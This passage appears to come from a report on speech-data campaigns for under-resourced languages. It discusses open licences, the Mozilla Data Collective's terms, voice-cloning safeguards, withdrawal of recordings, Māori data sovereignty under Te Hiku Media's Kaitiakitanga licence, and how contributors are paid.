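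Small local developers have the most to gain from open data. A start-up building a voice service in Odia cannot record thousands of people and may have no lawyer to negotiate access to another organisation's collection. Bhashini's *Data Sharing Policy* presents CC BY as a way to "level the playing field" with large companies. Marivate and colleagues, who released the South African dataset Swivuriso under CC BY, add that many researchers in poorer countries find restricted datasets hard to get.

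Bhashini also cites a national policy of sharing publicly funded data, which covers data that is "non-sensitive or non-personal". Voice recordings are usually personal data, so the policy supports publishing them only if they count as non-sensitive, which is doubtful when a recording can reveal who is speaking.

The main objection to open data is that it also helps the largest companies, which have the computing power to get more out of it. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some communities that had contributed enthusiastically to Common Voice began asking who benefits when a few companies absorb open datasets. Some still preferred full openness, while others wanted more control, transparency or payment.

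Bhashini's policy partly addresses this objection. In certain cases, Bhashini may withhold a dataset from users outside its "ecosystem" for up to six months, to give Indian start-ups and researchers a competitive advantage. CC BY treats all users alike, so an organiser cannot use the licence to favour local firms, but can give them access earlier. A start-up could then train a model and find its first customers before a foreign rival has the recordings.

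The delay works only if the early recipients keep the data to themselves. If they received it under CC BY, any of them could lawfully publish it on the first day. To prevent this, Bhashini would need a separate agreement with them, and the policy does not include one. The policy also does not define "ecosystem", so it is unclear whether the Indian office of an American company would get early access.

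### Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice volunteers had long asked for licences other than CC0 and a way to publish recordings they had collected elsewhere, according to Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*. Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective in November 2025. Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported that by May 2026 the platform was a separate British company hosting over 600 datasets from more than 190 organisations.

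Depositors can share data openly, require credit, limit use to education or research, restrict access to certain places or charge a fee. They can also require people to request access. The depositor then sees who is asking and what they plan to do, and must approve the request before the download starts. A small language association can therefore have the kind of control that the Language Bank has in Finland without running its own archive.

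Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) bar every downloader from trying to identify the people in a dataset. Unless the depositor's licence allows otherwise, downloaders also may not host copies elsewhere and must delete their copies if Mozilla closes their accounts. These last two rules give little protection to a depositor who chooses CC BY, because that licence lets users keep and republish the data.

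Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), depositors guarantee that they have all the legally required consents. Unless they opt out, they also give Mozilla an exclusive licence to host the dataset, which would stop them from placing it with a university archive as well. An organisation that changes its mind later has to write to Mozilla and wait for a reply.

The terms also bar data that "could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers", such as a voiceprint, unless Mozilla approves it in writing. Almost any speech recording fits this description, yet the platform lists voice recordings first among suitable data. Organisers should ask for written approval before they upload speech.

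Since October 2025, people have needed an account on a new platform, Mozilla Data Collective, to download Common Voice datasets. The platform's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* (2025) has the CC0 label, but downloaders must agree not to identify speakers and not to reshare the dataset. The second condition conflicts with CC0, which lets anyone republish. Mozilla could rely on it only as a contract with the account holder, and someone who gets the files from a third party has not agreed to that contract.

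### IndicVoices-R: from recognition to synthesis

Open licences let people use data in ways the organisers did not have in mind when collecting it. AI4Bharat collected IndicVoices mainly for speech recognition, often in noisy places. Speech synthesis used to depend on long, clean recordings of one person, but newer models learn from many voices and can then imitate an unfamiliar one from a short sample. This is called zero-shot synthesis or, when the aim is to copy a particular person, voice cloning.

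AI4Bharat wanted to build such models for Indian languages but had found little suitable speech online. It therefore took recordings from its speech recognition data and used a series of programs to separate speech from background noise, reduce echo and remove distortion. It then discarded clips that fell short on measures such as clarity, pitch and speaking rate. The result, IndicVoices-R, has 1,704 hours of speech from 10,496 people, an average of just under ten minutes each. The amount per language ranges from 9 hours for Gujarati to 175 hours for Assamese.

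AI4Bharat used the data to build what it describes as the first speech synthesis model for all 22 scheduled languages. This matters to blind people who need a screen reader in Bodo or Santali, and to people who cannot read. Adding IndicVoices-R to an existing synthesis dataset made a model better at imitating Indian speakers who were not in its training data. The team's measures include how closely the synthetic speech resembles the real speaker, so improving on that measure also makes voice cloning more convincing.

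It is unclear whether the speakers expected their recordings to be used for speech synthesis. AI4Bharat's project page and the *IndicVoices-R* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, explain the audio processing, but neither includes the consent text that speakers accepted or any information on whether AI4Bharat contacted them again. The CC BY licence permits the new use under copyright, but only the consent text could show whether the speakers had agreed to synthesis. AI4Bharat could clarify this by publishing that text with the dataset.

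BhashaDaan's terms mention speech synthesis, so its contributors at least had notice. But Bhashini's description of the sentence-reading task mentions only tools that turn speech into text.

To download IndicVoices-R, people log in to Hugging Face and share their contact details. The files contain each speaker's gender, age group and an identifier that links all of that person's clips. The page recorded 7,183 downloads in one month, though some were probably repeat or automated.

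### Voice cloning and the safeguards against it

Volunteers on the Common Voice forum discussed voice cloning around 2023 in the thread *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*. One volunteer, bozden, had recruited hundreds of people when cloning a voice still took hours of studio recordings, but by then a few seconds could be enough. Friends and relatives, mostly women, had each recorded several hours, and bozden feared that their voices could end up in pornography or talking sex dolls. Most of the recruits knew little about AI, and bozden felt obliged to warn them.

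Another volunteer, cjbaker, replied that synthesis and cloning are different. A model trained on many voices can speak in a voice that belongs to none of them, and for some languages Common Voice may be the only source of data for building such a model. I find this distinction persuasive for deciding what to permit, but it does not help an organiser who releases recordings under CC0, because the same recordings can be used for either purpose and the organiser cannot control which one a downloader chooses.

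Volunteers and organisers have tried or proposed several safeguards:

- **Banning cloning.** Bozden asked Common Voice to add a ban to its download conditions. The project closed the request because nobody can add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence. But Common Voice already asked downloaders not to identify speakers, so it could have asked them not to clone voices in the same way. Such a promise would bind only the people who made it.
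- **Regulating what models produce.** Mozilla Data Collective requires downloaders to keep personal data out of model outputs and to disclose that the outputs are machine-generated. A convincing imitation of a named person would probably break the first rule, although the terms do not mention cloning.
- **Setting standards without a binding clause.** Marivate and colleagues list safeguards against voice cloning and biometric profiling among Swivuriso's ethical protocols, and they publish guidance on responsible use. Under CC BY, users do not have to follow the guidance.
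- **Removing speaker identifiers.** This would make it harder to gather one person's clips. But researchers need the identifiers to divide the data into training and test sets, and a cloner may need only one clip.
- **Separate permissions.** Kathy Reid, another participant in the thread, proposed a data trust, a body that manages data according to contributors' wishes. Each person could allow recognition, synthesis or both.

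Reid's proposal is the best of these because it involves asking the speakers. She acknowledged that this would be cumbersome for a project that already had tens of thousands of contributors, and did not settle how the trust would enforce their choices. A new campaign that asks for separate permissions from the start could publish the synthesis recordings as a separate dataset.

### Following one withdrawal request

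Suppose a woman recorded 40 sentences last year and now wants the organiser to remove them. Her legal right to withdraw depends on the country and the legal basis, but the practical steps are similar everywhere.

The organiser first has to find her recordings in its master copy. In Finland, she only has to supply her random identifier.

Contributors who want their recordings removed from Common Voice fill in a contact form. An older Mozilla help page advises them to do this before deleting their profile, because afterwards nobody can link the recordings to them. Deleting only the profile leaves the recordings in the dataset, and Mozilla warns that it may not be able to honour every request. Recordings made without logging in can have a different identifier. Several people sometimes share one identifier, so deleting everything under a contributor's identifier could also remove someone else's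 recordings.

On BhashaDaan, her email may have no effect if Bhashini cannot match the recordings to her, for instance because she used a borrowed phone and gave no username. Bhashini may also keep any recordings that a law, police request or court case requires it to keep.

The organiser then has to deal with copies that other people have downloaded. Finland's organisers can contact each recipient, and the GDPR requires them to tell recipients about a deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Common Voice told the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open projects, that it keeps a list of downloaders so that it can notify them of deletions. But Mozilla Data Collective does not require downloaders to delete the clips of someone who withdraws.

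Such a list does not affect copies made by third parties. Mozilla has emptied *common_voice_13_0*, its own copy of an earlier release on Hugging Face. However, fsicoli's *common_voice_22_0*, a copy of a later release in more than 100 languages, was still online there in 2026. After Mozilla moved its datasets to the new platform, another user, mort666, duplicated that copy as *cv_corpus_v22*. Version 22 came out before the move, so neither user necessarily broke any rules. If the woman's clips are in that version, Mozilla can leave them out of its next release, but they will stay in the two copies unless the owners remove them.

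Some people who build on a dataset do act on withdrawals. On Hugging Face, m-wosik's *MCV_train_list_update* removed a dataset's entries for clips that Common Voice had deleted at speakers' request, and another user accepted the change. This was probably easy because the dataset kept a list of Common Voice clips. Organisers could encourage such updates by publishing the file names of withdrawn clips with each release.

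Data is hardest to remove from trained models. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, a talk about Mozilla Data Collective, concludes that individuals have no realistic way to do it. The sure way to remove a donor's recordings is to retrain the model without them. Few developers would do this for 40 sentences, but they could leave the recordings out the next time they train, if someone tells them about the request.

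If a donor withdraws after a model has been trained on her recordings, the remaining risk to her depends on the type of model. A speech recogniser cannot talk in her voice, and her sentences have little effect on how it works. Some synthesis models store a separate voice for each speaker in the training data, and a developer could delete hers. A zero-shot synthesis model needs a sample of her speech to imitate her, so the main danger is a surviving recording. Deleting copies of her clips would protect her from cloning more than retraining would, but the organiser has little control over those copies.

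An organiser can undo a donation completely only before the first release. It could tell contributors the release date and send them a reminder while they can still withdraw. After that date, the organiser can reliably remove a donation only from its own copy and future releases.

### How breaches come to light

Organisers are most likely to notice a breach when someone publishes the result. A copy on Hugging Face can show which dataset it came from, and developers may name their training data in a paper or on a model's page. A company that uses recordings in a private product leaves no such evidence.

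Even a publicly documented use may not lead to enforcement. In the forum thread *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a developer asked whether the ban on identifying Common Voice speakers also ruled out training speaker recognition software on the data, and pointed to a University of Lille publication that had already done this. Mozilla's reply encouraged a broad reading of the ban, under which nobody should match and group a contributor's clips, but said the legal team would have to explain its exact limits. The developer received no clear answer about what counted as a breach, and the reply did not address the Lille work.

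Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) lists watermarking, user-specific tagging and scans of data releases among the Collective's safeguards. In principle, tagging can work by giving each downloader a slightly different copy. This would help to trace a republished dataset to the account that downloaded it, but someone who trains a model in private publishes no copy to check. The announcement does not cover how well these safeguards work or whether they have caught anyone, and published cases of an organiser detecting a breach are hard to find.

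Mozilla's terms make depositors responsible for enforcing their own licences. Mozilla may monitor downloaders but has no duty to do so. Depositors must report suspected breaches, and Mozilla can then close the downloader's account. A small association that suspects a company abroad of a breach would still have to collect the evidence and bring the case itself. In Finland, a donor can complain to the data protection authority, which can investigate and order a recipient to stop using the speech.

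## Control by the language community

Contributors can give permission for their own recordings, but a model trained on those recordings affects everyone who speaks the language. Some Indigenous organisations therefore argue that the community should control its language data collectively. Māori organisations in New Zealand have worked this way for several years, long enough to show its benefits and difficulties.

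### Why individual consent may not be enough

A woman who records 80 sentences can license the sound of her voice, but developers mostly want the words, idioms and pronunciation she learned from other people. Whoever owns the finished speech recogniser can sell it to the language's other speakers, decide which accents it handles well, or use it to monitor their conversations. Those speakers gave no permission, and they may outnumber contributors a hundred to one.

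Refusing to take part does not protect individual speakers. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups, which limits the protection individual data rights can give. If enough of a person's neighbours record the dialect they share, a speech recogniser will work on that person's speech too.

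Supporters of community control want a say over large collections of language data and the tools built from them, not over who may speak the language. They can therefore accept the objection that nobody owns a language, that anyone may learn Māori, and that developers train models on English without asking the English. They also appeal to history. New Zealand's government suppressed the Māori language for decades, so many Māori distrust outsiders who want to manage it.

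The claim has some legal support in New Zealand. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over *taonga* (treasures, physical or not). Kukutai writes that the law recognises the language as a taonga belonging to the Māori people. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions. But the declaration is not binding, and it does not mention data for training AI.

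### CARE and Māori data sovereignty

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles of the open data movement, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles do not cover who decides or who benefits.

| CARE principle | Meaning | Question for a speech campaign |
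|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data | Will speakers get a working service? |
| Authority to control | They have the right to govern data about them and their knowledge | Can the community refuse a use? |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data must show how it supports self-determination | Does the organiser train local staff and report back? |
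| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including future use | Who assesses a use that nobody foresaw? |

CARE is a set of principles and not a licence, so organisers have to write it into contracts and procedures before it binds anyone.

Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori should govern data that is about them, from them or connected to them. In 2018 Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, set out six principles, reproduced in Open University's *Cultural Case Study*: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Under these principles, Māori have the right to control data from creation to reuse, and should store it in New Zealand whenever possible.

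*Respectful Handling of Data*, a set of course materials for BIOSCI 738, quotes principles that require free, prior and informed consent to underpin all collection. Where consent is less clearly defined, the principles require stronger governance to balance it, which would help with old recordings whose speakers have died. They also state that collective rights will prevail over individual rights in some contexts.

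Under these principles, Māori decide which data to restrict (*tapu*) and which to open (*noa*), so a community could follow every principle and still publish a dataset.

### Te Hiku Media and the Kōrero Māori competition

Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand and has been on air since 1990. In 2013 its staff met elders to discuss how to share its programmes online. The elders wanted people to hear the archive, and 84% of tribal members live outside the region. But the large platforms require users to sign over certain rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, as Lee recounts in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, written for the chip company Nvidia. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century.

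Transcribing the archive by hand was too slow, so Te Hiku decided to train a speech recogniser. It first explained the plan to elders, who came to the station to read phrases aloud. Their support mattered for the later campaign, but they were too few to supply all the speech needed. The Spinoff reports that in 2018 Te Hiku launched a public competition through an app called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori").

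More than 2,500 people signed up for Te Hiku's Māori campaign and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, giving over 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes each. Latvia's campaign took ten months to collect a similar amount. About 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, so Te Hiku attracted roughly one participant for every 90 fluent speakers, although some participants were learners.

Te Hiku promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori, and to act as guardian of the recordings instead of their owner. In its 2022 article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku attributes its success in collecting data partly to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station. The competition must also have encouraged people to keep reading, and nobody has tested how much each contributed. A government that copied the competition without 28 years of local radio behind it could get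 a much smaller response.

Te Hiku used the recordings to build its first Māori speech recogniser, and has since expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on Te Hiku's own test set. Kaituhi, an online transcription service, now uses the recogniser.

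The same paper describes a case in which community control changed a technical decision. Engineers had trained a new version that handled changes of speaker better and had a lower WER. But the language specialists noticed that it no longer recognized a feature of the northern dialect. Most Māori speakers pronounce *wh* like an English *f*, while many northerners pronounce it *h*. They say *hakarongo* ("listen") but write *whakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

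The specialists refused to release the model. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught it to write every *h* sound as *h*. They added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, with speakers from many regions, and over 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. This fixed the problem and further reduced the word error rate.

Te Hiku turned down several companies that offered to commercialise its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". Te Hiku does work with companies on its own terms, for example by training its models with Nvidia's free software on its own computers.

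### What the Kaitiakitanga licence allows

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga licence, each for a different tool or dataset:

| Material | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings that people share through Rongo, a pronunciation app | Improving Te Hiku's services and models, and Māori-led pronunciation research | Purposes that conflict with Māori values or do not support the language |
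| Papa Reo, an online service that gives other software access to Te Hiku's speech tools | Uses that fit Māori customs and values, after signing an agreement | Surveillance, tracking, building Māori datasets, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty |
| Kaituhi, the transcription service | Transcription | Building Māori datasets or language models |

The rules on building datasets protect Te Hiku's position as well as the speakers. Without these rules, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a rival speech recogniser on the transcripts.

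Standard open licences cannot impose such limits, and Te Hiku Media rejects them. In its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku accepts that open tools and data are valuable, but argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them, so opening everything would mainly help outsiders. It calls the licence a "living license", which lets Te Hiku respond to new uses but makes the terms less predictable for developers.

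Te Hiku decides who gets access. It judges requests by *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols) and is answerable to the trustees of its five tribes. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) gives priority to Indigenous communities and people who support them, and explains that Te Hiku's small team cannot answer every request. Some outsiders can use the service. *Papa Reo*, from the university research institute NZILBB, is free software for connecting to the service with an access token.

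Guardianship of the tools is separate from guardianship of the users' data. If another tribe's radio station sends recordings to Papa Reo, the station remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its models. People who use Rongo keep their recordings on their phones unless they choose to share them, in which case Te Hiku becomes the guardian.

Enforcement depends on contracts and technology. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. Users of Papa Reo sign a legally binding agreement and get access to a service instead of a copy of the model. Te Hiku can therefore cut off users who break the rules, which an organiser who has published files cannot do.

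### A synthetic voice for three tribes

Researchers at the University of Waikato applied similar ideas to speech synthesis. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Telkom University's repost of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes how Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded one person, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa, and got 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech. Katipa agreed to be the voice, and the project paid her.

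The team played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives. The listeners told the two apart 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voice is convincing enough to be useful and to need protection.

Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but to the collective from a Māori perspective, because she inherited the language from her ancestors and has a duty to protect it for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model. He wants guardianship to rest with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, "rather than the university". They were still discussing this in May 2026.

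This case shows most clearly why one person's consent may not be enough. It took fewer than eight hours of recordings from a single speaker to make a voice for a whole dialect. If Katipa had sold those recordings to a company, the resulting voice could have become the one that children in the region heard from their phones, and their parents would have had no say.

The tribes could also later approve a use that Katipa disliked, and the voice would still be recognisably hers. An agreement could let either party veto a use the other wanted. This would protect her better than the principle that collective rights may prevail, but it would block some uses that most people support.

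The money came from Google as an unrestricted gift. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that Keegan at first suspected a hoax. Google claimed no ownership, which shows that a community can take a company's money without handing over its data. But running the model also costs money, and the New Zealand company Catalyst IT has donated hosting and computing power for only a year.

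### Whisper and the limits of controlling one collection

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, having trained it on web audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian. The Māori portion was more than three times the amount Te Hiku had used for its early models. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues responded on Te Hiku's behalf in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023).

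They asked where OpenAI had found the Indigenous recordings, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build a model from them and release it. They made three further arguments:

- Free release of the model creates more opportunities for outside companies than for the communities themselves.
- Governments could adapt the model to monitor Indigenous groups.
- Only Māori should sell Māori language services, since others once tried to destroy the language.

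OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. The critique shows that OpenAI trained on Māori speech without asking Te Hiku, but not whose recordings it used, because OpenAI did not list its sources.

Te Hiku's licence could not prevent any of this, because a licence binds only the people who accept it and covers only the data its guardian holds. Anyone may be able to download a Māori speech on a video site, a radio interview or a recorded lesson. The problem is hard to avoid because reviving a language requires putting it where people will hear it, including on public broadcasts.

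More outside services have since appeared. ChatGPT and Claude write fluent Māori, and Gladia sells businesses a *Maori speech-to-text API*. By this measure, Te Hiku has not achieved its aim that only Māori should profit from Māori language technology.

Because Te Hiku controls its own collection, it can still keep elders' recordings private and prevent imitation of their voices. It also has speech that is scarce online. According to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, chatbots write the standardised Māori taught in schools and used on national television, whereas Te Hiku and the Waikato team work on regional speech. A company that wants good dialect recognition may still have to negotiate with Te Hiku.

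Control can also leave speakers without a good outside tool. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the critique, reports that Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper and greatly reduced its error rate, but decided on ethical grounds not to use such a model in its services. Speakers therefore went without any benefit that model could have brought while Te Hiku developed its own.

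Others have chosen to use Whisper. In *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai*, Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues (2024) improved its recognition of Hawaiian speech by adding a language model trained on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text. Two of the five researchers work at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, a centre of Hawaiian language teaching, and two work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Keoni Mahelona, who co-wrote the Whisper critique, is Native Hawaiian. People strongly committed to the same language can disagree about using a model that its speakers did not authorise.

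### Who speaks for the community

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but Kōrero Māori collected speech from all over New Zealand. A contributor from a southern tribe made Te Hiku the guardian of her recording without a say in choosing its trustees. This may be acceptable if she knew and trusted Te Hiku, but it is weaker than control by her own tribe. Keegan's plan avoids the problem by matching the guardian to the speaker's tribes.

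In its slides for SIGUL (2022), a workshop on languages with few resources, Te Hiku advises researchers who lead projects to consider whether they are in a position to make decisions for everyone in their group. It recommends Indigenous leadership, or at least an Indigenous majority in shared leadership, and real rather than token representation. It also advises against storing data at universities unless Indigenous people hold the keys.

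The boundary of the community is also disputed. About 30% of New Zealanders can say more than a few words of Māori, and many of them are not Māori by descent. Te Hiku's position gives control to people of Māori descent, including those who don't speak the language, but not to fluent speakers without Māori ancestry. Descent is a reasonable basis for authority, since the state once suppressed the language because its speakers were Māori, but it leaves out people who use the tools every day.

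Dissent within the group is harder to accommodate. Suppose a Māori software developer wants to publish an open dataset so that anyone can build a screen reader. Te Hiku cannot stop her from recording willing speakers and releasing the recordings under an open licence. But she may not use Kaituhi to transcribe them, and she would need Te Hiku's approval to work with its archive. To change those restrictions, she would have to go through Te Hiku or its tribes, since the published licence names no independent body that could hear an appeal.

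Te Hiku and other guardians could publish each request, their answer and their reasons, with personal details removed. This would help members hold them to account, because members could see whether guardians were refusing uses that many speakers wanted.

Members who oppose release have even less protection under an open licence, because the community cannot recall the data by a later vote. A community that keeps its data can still publish it later, so where opinion is divided there is good reason to start with restricted access and reconsider after a fixed period.

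### Does restriction slow useful tools?

No study has compared two similar languages, one with open data and one under community control. Te Hiku's results show that restricted data can produce a good recogniser, and its specialists noticed an error that outsiders would probably have missed. The results do not show what other developers might have built with the same recordings, such as subtitles for schools or dictation for doctors. Te Hiku acknowledges it cannot answer every request, so some useful projects may be waiting.

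Other communities may also lack the large archive, trusted staff and public money that Te Hiku had. The state agreed to fund Te Hiku's Papa Reo research for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, the public radio broadcaster.

Community-controlled projects also rely on software that others share openly. Te Hiku built its first recogniser with Mozilla's free software, and the Waikato voice also uses open-source tools. If everyone restricted their work as Te Hiku does, neither project could have started so cheaply. Te Hiku defends this imbalance as affirmative action, arguing that wealthy companies and formerly suppressed communities do not start from the same position. The argument is persuasive for language data, which those companies can exploit and the community cannot replace.

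### Language data as a public good

Kaur and colleagues argue the opposite in India's voice technology report. They want the state to fund language data as shared infrastructure and, by default, give everyone access, subject to privacy and other safeguards. In their view, a large, representative dataset is expensive, and companies have little reason to pay for one when a narrow collection meets their needs. Companies will record Hindi but neglect languages with fewer speakers or poorer customers. Restricting access also wastes some of a recording's value, because one developer's use of it does not prevent another's.

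Kaur and colleagues are concerned about neglect. Bhili is outside India's official list of languages, and its speakers would probably welcome a company that built them a recogniser. Te Hiku is concerned about companies that have already arrived uninvited. Making data free solves the problem of neglect better than the problem of uninvited companies.

Te Hiku answers the public-good argument by saying that equal access does not bring equal benefit. Many people can use a dataset at once, but they compete for the same customers. If a global company offers free Māori transcription, Te Hiku will find it harder to support Kaituhi. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a similar warning from the technologist Amber Craig that communities lose value when they keep giving data to companies that do not care about them.

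Supporters of public data can answer that closing a collection does little to stop these companies, as Whisper shows, but excludes small local firms that have no other source. A guardian can also become a monopoly, and taxpayers who fund a dataset have a claim to use it.

Kaur and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that current practices leave communities without recognition or a share of the benefits, and recommend credit, benefit-sharing and "copyleft" licences for publicly funded data. Copyleft requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to do so on the same terms. It would stop a company from closing off an improved dataset but not let a community refuse a use such as surveillance. It is also uncertain whether a model trained on the data counts as an adapted version.

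Public funding does not have to mean open data. New Zealand's government funds Papa Reo, although Te Hiku will not openly release the Māori data and decides on requests for access by Māori custom. The public gets language services and a stronger local institution instead of the files. Licences such as Esethu and Nwulite Obodo, written with African languages in mind, fall between this approach and open release by treating local and outside users differently.

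On balance, the case for community control is stronger where outsiders are already exploiting the language, its speakers have reason to distrust the state, and a trusted body can manage the data. Where companies ignore a language and no such body exists, restricting the data may leave speakers with no language tools.

### When a state campaign could adopt it

For Finnish or Latvian, community control would change little, since most speakers can already vote for the government that backs the campaign. It would matter more for minorities within a state. Finland has an elected Sámi Parliament, which could act as guardian if the Finnish campaign were extended to the Sámi languages. Some tribal areas of north-east India have elected councils that could do the same. Latgalian speakers in Latvia would first have to agree on who represents them.

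The state would need to settle four things before recording begins:

- **Who the guardian is.** Speakers must have a way to choose and replace its members.
- **What contributors accept.** The consent text should explain that the guardian will decide on later uses, and which decisions stay with the individual.
- **Where the data sits.** The guardian should control the access keys. RNZ (2026) describes Te Pā Tūwatawata, a Māori-led storage service that encrypts data in transit and in storage.
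- **Who pays.** Reviewing requests and running servers continue long after the publicity ends.

An organiser cannot impose these terms on recordings it has already released under CC0. It could still apply them to new recordings, for instance by keeping stories from elders under community control while leaving older read sentences open.

The state would have to give up the right to decide alone. It could not promise start-ups immediate access, add the recordings to a shared pool such as Common Voice, or count every hour towards a national open-data target. Restrictions on surveillance would also apply to its own police and immigration officers, which may be the hardest concession. Kukutai told The Spinoff that government "has a hard time" giving up control and stepping aside.

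A ministry that keeps the budget can also put pressure on the guardian at every renewal. Te Hiku's slides recommend that the Indigenous group receive the funds and distribute them to its partners, which reverses the usual order in which a ministry or university pays a community for recordings. A state serious about handing over control would fund the guardian for longer than the campaign and agree in advance on a successor, chosen by the speakers, in case the guardian closes.

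## Payment and shared returns

A community that controls its data can bargain over what it gets in return. In most campaigns, the organiser alone decides what to offer, from a badge on a website to a promised share of licence fees. So far, contributors have received little money except through wages and stipends.

### Badges, certificates and vouchers

BhashaDaan's terms are unfavourable to volunteers. Bhashini invites visitors to become a *bhasha samarthak*, or supporter of the language, and volunteers earn a badge but no money. In exchange, they release their recordings for any use and agree to cover the government mission's losses if a claim arises.

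The Puno Quechua campaign in Peru, which ran in January and February 2026, gave participants certificates and vouchers. Research funders in Britain, Austria, France and the United States supported the work. Huaman and colleagues don't report the vouchers' value or the conditions for getting one. They report that of the 396 volunteers who registered, 151 contributed something and 31 completed the full campaign. Nobody ran the campaign with larger vouchers or none, so the figures don't show how much the vouchers affected participation.

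### Wages for speakers and transcribers

IndicVoices paid every speaker. Javed and colleagues counted a recording session, which took one to four hours, as half a day's work and paid the region's usual half-day wage, as long as the participant agreed. They give no amounts in rupees. Because the fee is flat, people with slow phones or little practice at reading aloud earn less per hour, and someone who needs four hours earns a quarter as much per hour as someone who finishes in one. Linking the fee to local wages also means that people in poorer districts get less for the same amount of speech.

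The Kenyan AfriVoices-KE project published its rates. Wanzare and colleagues paid speakers 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about 15 US dollars) per validated hour of speech and transcribers 5,000 shillings per hour. The project collected about 3,000 hours from 4,777 people, so the average speaker earned around 1,250 shillings, or 10 dollars.

Speakers earn the 2,000 shillings for an hour of validated speech. The team's trials showed that this takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, but that people read only about 350 in an hour of raw recording. A reader therefore has to record for more than two hours to earn the payment, which comes to 700–875 shillings per hour of recording. This excludes time spent choosing sentences, repeating bad takes and waiting for uploads. Speakers responding to open questions needed at least 40 accepted answers to reach a validated hour, because each answer was limited to 90 seconds.

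Payment by the validated hour protects the organiser from paying for unusable speech, but it passes the cost of failures on to speakers, including some failures that were not their fault. The recording app crashed, used a lot of mobile data and was unreliable on older budget phones. The app showed speakers how many of their clips reviewers had accepted, rejected or not yet checked, and many said this motivated them to continue.

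If the transcribers' rate of 5,000 shillings is for an hour of audio, transcribing the 2,250 hours of unscripted speech would cost about 11 million shillings, compared with 6 million for all the speakers. German transcribers of dialect needed five to eight minutes for each minute of speech. At that speed, the rate would come to 625–1,000 shillings per hour worked.

Transcribers elsewhere may do worse. Kaur and colleagues report that India has few formal channels connecting companies that need transcripts with transcribers, so workers often get much less than the companies pay. Researchers on the Vaani project told them that the work is demanding and not well paid, which discourages people from taking it up. This helps explain why so much Indian speech still has no transcript.

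Paying contributors also means identifying them. Finland's campaign never needed its donors' names, but the Kenyan project asked for identity documents and phone numbers, which made many participants uncomfortable. Many also expected cash as soon as they finished recording and doubted they would be paid. Wanzare and colleagues recommend explaining the payment schedule during sign-up and working through local people whom participants already trust.

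### Free tools and access

Speakers may also benefit from the technology itself. Huaman and colleagues publicly released their Puno Quechua speech recognisers. The best one needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 30 for the strongest general model they tested, so it can run on ordinary hardware. This matters in a region where few people can write Quechua. But the released models are useful mainly to developers, and voice input for phones is still a future aim. The best recogniser also has a word error rate of 27.4% on speech from radio and social media, compared with 2.1% on the campaign's own read sentences.

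Catalonia's Aina project, a government-backed language technology programme, offers a collective return. Kaur and colleagues describe it as an exchange in which citizens donate data and get public benefits, such as the preservation of Catalan and public funding for local start-ups that build apps with the data. The money goes to the start-ups, and speakers benefit if the resulting apps work for them, which is less certain for people with a Balearic accent than for those in Barcelona.

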